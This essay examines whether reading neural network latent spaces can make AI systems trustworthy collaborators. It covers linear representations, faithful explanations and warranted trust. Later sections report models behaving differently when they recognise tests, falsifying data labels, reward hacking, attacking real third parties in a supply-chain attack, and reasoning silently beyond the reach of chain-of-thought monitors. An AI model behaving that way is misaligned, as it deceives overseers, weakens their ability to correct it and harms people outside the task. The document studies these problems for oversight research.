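# Can Reading Neural Network Latent Spaces Make AI Trustworthy Enough for Human-AI Collaboration?

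## What is a latent space, and when is trust in a collaborator justified?

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents and computes internally, in terms people can understand. A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training process, not a programmer, sets the weights, which are the numbers that govern this arithmetic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a network's makers therefore decide how it learns but not what it learns. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

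Much of the interest in narrowing that gap concerns trust. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) expect that understanding AI systems better will make it possible to use them in safety-critical and ethically sensitive settings. Researchers have pursued this understanding by inspecting the internals of existing models and by building models that are interpretable from the start. A more speculative route would link people to machines through brain-computer interfaces, which record brain activity and turn it into signals a computer can use. Whether any of this could justify treating an AI as a working partner depends on what people can learn from a network's internal numbers and on when trust is justified.

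### From a word to a point in space

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, repeatedly computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) follows a single token, such as "apple", through this process. The model first converts the token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is the same whatever the surrounding text. It then adds information about the token's position. At this stage the list supports only crude guesses about the next token, such as "pie".

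The list then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes the token's own list. Both add their results to the list instead of replacing it, so a running total (the residual stream) builds up from block to block. If the earlier text was about share prices, the blocks can shift the list for "apple" towards the company and away from the fruit. After the last block, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token from among the likely ones.

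An activation is the list of numbers a layer produces for one input. Just as three numbers locate a point in a room, a few thousand numbers locate a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but distance and direction work the same way in it. A layer's latent space is the space of all the activations it can produce. Inputs with similar activations lie close together in it, so different cats form a cluster, in Beckmann and Queloz's example.

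The term also refers more narrowly to the compressed code inside an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. In *Interactive Visual Exploration of Latent Spaces for Explainable AI*, Metta, Cappuccio and Rinzivillo built an interface for exploring such spaces, with between 4 and 64 dimensions. Moving along one axis might widen the smile on a face or gradually change how a blood cell looks. In language models, a single axis seldom means anything on its own, probably because a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions (the superposition hypothesis).

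### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents. The idea that features are directions draws heavily on work on word embeddings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that in 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". This means that about the same step through the space leads from any of various male words to its female counterpart. The pattern did not always hold, however. One set of embeddings, GloVe, reportedly solved 75% of analogy puzzles on some tests but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

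The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such findings. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives it a compact form. If an activation h encodes n concepts, and each concept has its own vector c, then

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

In this picture, the activation for a sentence about the Matterhorn is a sum of vectors for tallness, pyramids, mountain peaks and so on. Storing features by adding them suits a network because a later layer can pick out one feature with a weighted sum, which layers already compute.

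Lee and colleagues review work in which Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that detect one property from activations) on a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes for black versus white stones were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99%. The network represented the board relative to the player, so researchers who tested only for colour might have concluded that it had no linear representation of the board.

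There are also clear exceptions to the claim that all features are directions. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in the models that researchers have examined, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on spirals. In one study, the relation between a country and its capital was linear but the relation between a company and its chief executive was not, apparently because countries and their capitals appear together more often in training text. The weaker claim that some features are directions is nearly impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues would replace it with claims about one feature, in one layer of one model, on one set of data.

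### What a score does and does not show

Take a layer with only three numbers, and suppose that for some word its activation is (2, 1, −1). Suppose too that researchers have found a direction, (0.5, 1, 0.5), that goes with medical text. To read the feature they take the dot product, which means multiplying the lists position by position and adding up:

(2 × 0.5) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) = 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5

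They then compare 1.5 with a threshold that separated medical from non-medical examples in their data. If the threshold is 1, the reading is "medical".

They have learned that this point lies further along the chosen direction than the cut-off. The score of 1.5 has no natural unit, since doubling the direction's length would double the score. For a gradable property such as loudness, a higher score may well track a louder scene. But for a feature that stands for a thing, Beckmann and Queloz suggest treating the score as how strongly the model represents that thing as relevant, rather than as an amount.

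Quite different activations can also produce the same score: the point (3, 0, 0) gives 1.5 as well. If an unrelated feature has the direction (1, 0, 0), a text with a lot of that feature and no medicine in it would still register as medical. Overlapping directions produce this sort of interference. The label may also be wrong even when the classifier works, because a probe picks up whatever correlates with its training examples, so the direction might track Latin vocabulary instead of medicine.

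Even if the label is right, the model may not use the information. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it to produce the output, and a probe can establish only the first. To test for use, researchers have to intervene. In the toy case, subtracting the direction once from the activation leaves (1.5, 0, −1.5), whose score is zero. Researchers can put this altered activation back, run the remaining layers, and see whether the output becomes less medical. If the output doesn't change, the network may have represented the information without using it in the answer.

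In the best-known intervention of this kind, Templeton and colleagues amplified a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. When they fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects output, but weaker evidence about the feature's role at ordinary strengths.

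### Faithful and plausible explanations

A score like this is a measurement for researchers. It differs from an explanation shown to a user, such as a heat map over the words that supposedly mattered or a paragraph of reasons, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that tools for inspecting a model's internal computation assume technical expertise, and that almost everything known about how users read interpretability output comes from other methods. The existing evidence is discouraging, since people looking at heat maps attribute causal meaning to highlighted regions that the model does not rely on.

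Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

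An explanation can help people even when it is completely unfaithful to the model, so testing whether explanations help does not show whether they are faithful. In a second invented case of theirs, a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those answers, and do better at their task, even though every heat map misrepresents the model. Human approval is no test of faithfulness either, because a person who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model.

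The problem is worse with language models because they can write their own explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. It also notes that a faithful explanation may be too technical for anyone outside the field to act on. Perfect faithfulness is impossible because an explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

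### Trust, and when it is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trusting an AI model as believing that it will keep to some contract and accepting being vulnerable to what it does. This is stricter than the everyday sense of trust, which is roughly feeling good about a system. The contract can be any stated behaviour, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. Vulnerability requires risk. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score can trust it because an inaccurate score may lead to a default, but someone who already knows the answer risks nothing by using the model and so is not trusting it.

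A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, whether or not anyone believes it can. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If trust doesn't change, something other than trustworthiness caused it. Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and good interfaces, so a user who judges a model by its interface will often be right, but this trust is unwarranted because it would persist even if the model became much worse. By this definition, even trust in an excellent system can be unwarranted. That sounds harsh but seems correct, because nothing would warn the user if the system deteriorated.

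Warranted trust can come from a system's record or from its reasoning, as a patient may trust a doctor for her history of correct diagnoses or for the studies she cites. Trust based on reasoning is warranted only if the user understands how the model actually reasons and has grounds to regard that reasoning as good. An explanation must therefore be faithful to the model's actual reasoning. If it would look just as convincing when the model was broken, it cannot support warranted trust, however much trust it produces.

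Trust is an attitude, distinct from reliance, which is how people act on a system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Calibrated reliance, which the paper calls appropriate reliance, avoids both. If a system is right about 90 of 100 scans, a physician who accepts all of its advice gets 90 right and over-relies on the other ten. Neither her accuracy nor her rate of agreement would show that she cannot tell good advice from bad. Someone may also have to use a system they distrust, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to reliance.

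### How trustworthy is trustworthy enough?

Human-AI collaboration ranges from advice to delegation. A physician may accept or reject a system's prediction about a patient, an example *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) uses to illustrate reliance. At the other extreme, a person hands an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) a day of programming work and looks at the result in the evening. In arrangements between these two, reliance shifts as the work goes on. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who accepts a coding assistant's suggestions quickly, starts checking everything after a few errors, and relaxes again once the assistant proves reliable.

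People do much the same with human colleagues, but with more information. Chen and colleagues note that an AI system lacks the reputation, expected role and accountability that help people make sense of a colleague's mistake, and users often take fluent output as a sign of correctness.

How trustworthy a collaborator must be depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists task properties that bear on how to delegate, including criticality (how bad a failure would be), verifiability (how hard and expensive it is to check the result) and reversibility (whether the effects can be undone, as they can after drafting an email but not after sending it). A mathematical proof that a computer can check requires hardly any trust in whoever produced it, while open-ended research requires either a great deal of trust or expensive oversight.

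An agent that gets one job in a hundred wrong will write about two bad emails in two hundred drafts, which the sender notices and deletes. If the same agent is allowed to clear out two hundred databases unsupervised, it will destroy about two that should have been kept, so its error rate is good enough only for the drafts. Programming falls between these cases. Automated tests catch some faults at once, but a security hole or badly organised code may not show for months, and a change that is easy to discard in the evening can be very hard to reverse once customers depend on it. When a simple check can establish whether the work is right, nobody needs to know how the agent produced it. Readings of a model's internals would matter most for work that is hard to check and hard to undo, where a mistaken reading would also do the most damage.

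## Why might seeing inside an AI justify trusting it?

Anyone who hands over work that is hard to check and hard to undo has to judge the worker beforehand. With an AI, the usual evidence is how it has behaved so far. People who want to look inside think this evidence leaves a gap, and that readings of the model's internal states could fill it. Their case comes down to five premises:

1. Good behaviour in the past does not guarantee good behaviour in new conditions.
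2. What a model will do depends on its internal states.
3. People can read those states faithfully and completely enough for the purpose.
4. The readings reach the people who rely on the model, or someone on whom those people can rely.
5. Those people then rely on the model more accurately, accepting more of its good work and less of its bad.

If all five hold, seeing inside an AI can give people better grounds for trusting it than its behaviour alone can, though those grounds may still not be enough for a particular job.

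Premise 1 needs little defence. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively and urge them into impulsive decisions. According to *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off but had no good way to find the cause, and the fault became clear only when users reported it.

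When people want to judge a model before it acts, the argument needs a stronger claim than Premise 2, which looks trivial because a network computes its output from its input, its weights and the activations in between. When an agent drafts emails on Monday, its activations don't determine what it will do to a database on Friday, because Friday's input doesn't exist yet. A monitor that reads activations while the agent works on the database avoids this problem, but an audit before deployment has to find a lasting tendency in the model that will also govern its behaviour on untested inputs.

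How faithful and complete a reading must be depends on its use. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (*Hastings Center Report*) argues that explanations that only approximate a black-box system's reasoning can still improve the combined accuracy of a clinician and an AI. Such an approximation might help a physician decide which scans to look at again but be useless for finding out whether a model is deceiving its developers.

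Most AI users will never look at an activation, so premise 4 usually depends on an auditor, and few outsiders are able to act as one. *Whatever the Odds*, a blog essay (Henry, 2026), describes a Toronto lecture in which Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, called for independent verification that developers are managing the risks of AI. He thought it unfortunate that so much rested on three researchers from the evaluation group METR, who had reviewed private evidence at Anthropic. An auditor's approval supports warranted trust only if the auditor would have withheld it from a worse system. Even then, premise 5 can fail because people misread explanations, for example by mistaking the bright regions of a heat map for causes.

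### Three routes

Researchers who inspect existing models need all five premises and depend most on premise 3. This approach is attractive because the models are already capable enough to be useful as colleagues, but it is difficult because nobody designed them to be readable.

Building a model to be interpretable from the start satisfies much of premise 3. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts concepts that people have named, such as a narrowed joint in an X-ray, and then decides from those alone. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. The concepts still have to mean what their names suggest, and people still have to receive the readings and use them well. Unlike inspecting existing models, this approach also assumes that an interpretable model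 can do the job well enough. That is plausible for grading X-rays but much less obvious for a day of programming.

A brain-computer interface reads the person's brain activity, not the AI's internal states, so it cannot make premise 3 true. At best it would help with premises 4 and 5, by carrying information between person and machine faster or by detecting doubts the person has not voiced. It would still depend on one of the other routes to supply useful information about the AI, and sending that information faster would not make it more accurate.

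### The advocates' case

The best-known statement of the case is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei argues that many of AI's risks arise because developers cannot explain in detail why their models behave as they do. Developers struggle to rule out misaligned models, which might take harmful actions their makers never intended, because they cannot predict a model's behaviour from its internal mechanisms. They can find a "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, only by chance. Lenders cannot use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation.

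Amodei's argument is most persuasive about deceit. Developers can question a model and watch what it does, but a deceptive model would distort this evidence by giving reassuring answers. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which is not quite useless but is unreliable. Evidence from inside the model might avoid the problem if a model's computation is harder to disguise than its answers.

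He hopes for a "brain scan", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any faults, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after prescribing a drug. Anthropic had already tried something like the diagnostic step. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

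That exercise shows that the tools can contribute to a diagnosis when investigators know there is something to find, but not how often they would find a fault nobody had planted. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case those features covered about 3% at most. He bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but thought that AI systems might match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also declared a commercial interest, since Anthropic meant to use interpretability to win customers in industries that need explanations.

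Goodfire is optimistic about understanding neural networks because researchers can record every number in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they can pay for, whereas biologists work with indirect and imperfect measurements. On this view, it would be strange if networks turned out to be harder to understand than cells. In another essay, *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry argues that the phrase "black box" conflates the claim that nobody can look inside a model with the claim that nobody fully understands what is there. Only the second is true for someone who has the model's weights.

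Henry's comparison also shows that access can fall far short of understanding. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what it does. Researchers can intervene on an artificial network far more easily than on a worm, but access only makes it possible for premise 3 to be true.

### Doctors, drugs and other opaque things

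One objection to the whole argument is that people rightly trust many things they cannot see into. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. A physician's judgement about an unusual patient often draws on associations she could not fully explain. In each case, a record of results justifies the trust.

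A plausible but wrong explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory about how breast cancer recurs implied that they should remove as much tissue as possible. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. If doctors had given less weight to the explanation and more to the results, many patients would have avoided unnecessary tissue removal. Some writers conclude that preferring interpretable medical AI to more accurate systems may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

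Philosophers had already developed a general version of this objection for computer simulations. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) take the relevant elements to be the steps that justify the result, and take knowing them to mean having access to them and being able to check them in a finite time. Someone who understands a computer's circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but no human could do this for a climate simulation, even with a record of every step.

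The distinction between access and checking matters for Goodfire's optimism. Complete access to a language model's activations does not let a person check them all, because there are too many numbers to survey.

Durán and Formanek propose a theory they call computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in a belief if it results from a reliable computer simulation, whether or not she can follow the steps. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good espresso from a bad machine is luck, but a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's will be good too, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

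She does need some reason to think it reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. These transfer unevenly to language models. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations behind it, but nobody has written equations for good answers to arbitrary requests. Validation compares outputs with measurements, which works for a scan that a biopsy will later check but not for open-ended research. Robustness analysis tests whether quite different models agree, as when Ajelli and colleagues compared an epidemic simulation that tracked individual Italians with one that tracked whole populations. Language models trained on much the same text may agree because they share a mistake. That leaves the track record and expert knowledge, and Durán and Formanek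 consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own.

They say that the account applies beyond simulations only where there are suitable methods for establishing reliability. Durán has since applied it to algorithms in general, as an alternative to justifying them by exposing their inner workings. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, doubts that such accounts fit easily with the common view that scientific knowledge rests on relationships of trust. The worry seems right for collaboration too, since an espresso machine can't answer for its mistakes as a colleague can.

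Humphreys recommended no longer insisting on transparency where opacity is unavoidable, and instead improving models by trial and error. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, agrees that a record of success matters but thinks Humphreys gives up on transparency too early, because it comes in parts and people can often have some of them. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, with its data and hardware. Much interpretability research is an attempt to recover the algorithm a network has learned, which would provide functional transparency. A probe reading on a single input provides a small piece of run transparency.

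Creel's best reason for wanting these partial views is that a system's track record is sometimes unobtainable. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have considered using deep learning to choose which particle collisions to keep, about 100 out of some 600 million each second. If the network discarded the interesting ones, the physicists would have trouble discovering this from their results, because the evidence would be gone. Often a computation can be checked only by another computation, and then examining how the system reached its result is one of the few ways to catch a fault.

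Trust based on interpretability still needs a reliabilist justification, however. Durán and Formanek point out that a simulation that depends on a faulty random-number generator is not reliable, so any method used to justify trust in a process must itself be reliable. A probe or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as sums of learned features) is also a computational process, and usually an opaque one. People who trust its readings are therefore relying on the tool's track record, and they need evidence that it has been right about other models, ideally ones whose faults they already knew.

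### When a record is weak evidence

An AI's track record is a good guide to its future performance only if new situations resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. One neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, yet it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have denied them the treatment that kept their risk low. Defenders of opaque systems reply that the hospital would be using the predictions for a decision nobody had validated them for. That is fair, but someone first has to notice that predicting risk under usual care is different from deciding who can go home, and a high accuracy figure would not have revealed this.

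Good test results can be weaker evidence for an AI system than for a drug, because a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. This has already made a safety evaluation unreliable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests until researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested, after which the rate rose to roughly 8%.

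Tests catch faults that a model doesn't conceal, and a record from real use is good evidence wherever people can see how the work turned out. Henry therefore goes too far in concluding that if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, no number of passed tests proves anything. But a model's record cannot distinguish a sound model from one that behaves well until it meets a condition it has not yet met. A comment under Nanda (2025), *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, points out that if a safe model and a dangerous one give identical results in an evaluation, the evaluation cannot tell them apart. If they gave identical, safe results on every possible input, there would be no remaining danger, but no evaluation covers every input.

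Human colleagues may also behave well only when someone is watching. Employers manage this risk with references, contracts, supervision and the threat of dismissal, and they know a good deal about human motives. They have much less information about a model, particularly a new version. An update can change a model's behaviour overnight, as ChatGPT's users found, so part of its earlier record may no longer apply.

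### Finding a fault and ruling one out

These arguments support looking inside a model, but they don't show that doing so can settle whether to trust it. Neel Nanda, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he gave up that view in his 2025 post. He argues that advocates of interpretability recognise the problems with judging a model by its behaviour but tend to overlook equally deep problems with reading its internals. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, and thinks that failing to find misalignment is only weak evidence that the model is aligned.

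An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 10% of models of some type are misaligned, and that an interpretability tool flags 60% of the misaligned ones and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned and 900 are sound. The tool flags 60 of the misaligned models and 45 of the sound ones, so the probability that a flagged model is misaligned is

60 / (60 + 45) ≈ 57%

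The tool passes the other 40 misaligned models, along with 855 sound ones. The probability that a model with a clean result is misaligned is therefore

40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5%

A flag raises the probability that a model is misaligned from 10% to 57%. That is enough to stop a deployment and investigate, though 45 of the 105 flagged models would be sound. A clean result usefully cuts the probability by roughly half, to 4.5%, but someone who would not trust an agent with a database at 10% has little reason to do so at 4.5%. To reduce the risk to one in a thousand with the same false alarm rate, the tool would have to flag more than 99% of misaligned models.

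This asymmetry depends on the tool's error rates and could reverse if they were different. If a tool flagged 95% of misaligned models but also 40% of sound ones, a flag would raise the probability of misalignment only to about 21%, while a clean result would lower it to under 1%. Nanda's point applies to tools that miss a lot, and he expects interpretability tools to keep doing so. A feature may be spread over many neurons, and the methods for separating features leave errors. Researchers also have no known correct answer against which to check their account of a model. Models seem to contain some clean structure but also a long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns, and nobody knows how much of this a person must understand before concluding that deception is absent.

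One reader of the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this problem by running only the part they understood and leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for roughly 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they addressed. Google DeepMind's team also judged, later in 2025, that near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach. A third reader proposed a less demanding goal of establishing whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. This trend would be easier to measure than the absence of deception, but only if newer models were no better than older ones at keeping deception out of the readings.

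Nanda concludes that developers should combine several imperfect methods. In an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and didn't expect anything else to do so either. Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a second tool in the example had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, two clean results would bring the probability of misalignment down to about 2%, but if it missed exactly the same models as the first tool, the probability would stay at 4.5%. A weak method of reading a model's internals can therefore add more to a set of behaviour tests than another behaviour test would, provided it misses different models.

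Developers can destroy that independence by training models on the tool's results. Amodei recommends treating interpretability like a hidden exam, and being very hesitant to train production models on its results or to consult it too often during a training run. In the example, suppose developers kept training until the tool stopped raising flags, and this taught models to hide misalignment instead of removing it. The tool might then flag only 5% of misaligned models, the same share as of sound ones, and a clean result would leave the probability of misalignment unchanged at 10%.

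## Are behaviour tests and a model's written reasoning enough?

Developers would not need to read activations if black-box methods, which look only at inputs and outputs, revealed enough about a model. They can test how the model behaves, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before its answer) and ask it about itself. This takes much less work than reverse-engineering a network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, interviewed 25 experts for a report it published in May 2026. Its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems. But they depend on properties that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in text and a limited ability to game tests.

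AISI has since measured some of these properties in new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. It is a problem only when it changes the model's behaviour, as it apparently did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that recognised every test but behaved the same way everywhere would be as easy to evaluate as one that recognised none. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance".

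Models now very often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. For almost every good result in the Claude test, one possible explanation is therefore that the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested. The 96% doesn't show that this happened, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it.

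How often a model's reasoning shows awareness of being tested depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a method designed to resemble real work as closely as possible. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put Astra into six artificial scenarios, the rate was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

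In one of Apollo's scenarios, a simulated research task, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs (36%) and Astra in 17 of 10,000 (0.17%). But Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and because the testing had lasted only three days.

OpenAI tried to remove the effect of test awareness from its comparison of Astra and Sol. Across all the coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, the reduction was about 57%. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might. Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for unstated awareness, but cheema objects that the company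 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the model needs that estimate more than another count of how often test awareness appears.

Awareness of being tested can also seem to excuse bad results, since an attack looks less alarming if the model thought its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a case from AISI's own cybersecurity testing. Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people depend on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications of the test, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers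 asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. However, AISI found that Astra, too, attacked outside targets in simulated cybersecurity tasks and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But a model that is sometimes wrong about what is real is dangerous whatever its intentions. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones, much as Nanda argued about the results of interpretability tools.

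### Reasoning in writing

A test shows what a model did, and its chain of thought may show why. OpenAI expects that monitors could recognise many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. Subtler faults are harder to recognise this way. If a model does poor work on a research project, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. A human partner most needs another source of evidence for this kind of work.

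Early results on written reasoning were encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the chain of thought of a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model. This matters for collaboration because people will increasingly have to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

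*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason why monitoring a model through its written reasoning should work. When a model writes out its reasoning, it performs better, and more of the relevant computation happens in natural language. But the model generates this text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation in the model's layers.

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by asking the model a question with and without a hint that might sway its answer. If the answer changes, the hint had an influence, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. OpenAI ran such a test on health questions, where the hint was, judging by the test's name, the patient's own opinion. The hint shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the hint more often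 than those of its predecessor, Sol.

Such failures of faithfulness matter less than they seem to. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is only about whether a reader can detect something the model did. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that monitorability is enough for most practical purposes. Suppose an agent plans to delete a folder to free up disk space, and its reasoning leaves out most of why it chose that folder. If the reasoning mentions that the folder holds the only backup, a monitor can still stop the deletion.

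OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean², which is the share of bad runs the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good runs it lets pass. A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and passes 90% of good ones scores

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it catches every bad run but passes no good ones. On this measure, monitors that can read the chain of thought do substantially better than monitors that see only actions, and they generally do better when the reasoning is longer.

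### Less to read

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out conditions that must all hold for monitoring a model's written reasoning to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex work, the text must be readable, and it must reflect the actual computation. The monitor must also catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it would from actions alone.

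Models' need for written reasoning has weakened most visibly. AISI gave Astra competition mathematics problems and required it to answer without written working. AISI rates each problem by how long a good student would take to solve it, then finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra's estimate might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in its training data. 凤凰网科技 reports AISI's December figures as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 minutes for the models tested before it.

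A day of programming still takes far more thought than a model can do silently, so most of an agent's work should continue to leave a written trace. But the most important step may take little thought. An agent moving a company's records to a new database needs long reasoning to plan the move but almost none to decide to skip the backup, and a model that can do half an hour's mathematics silently can certainly make that decision without writing it down.

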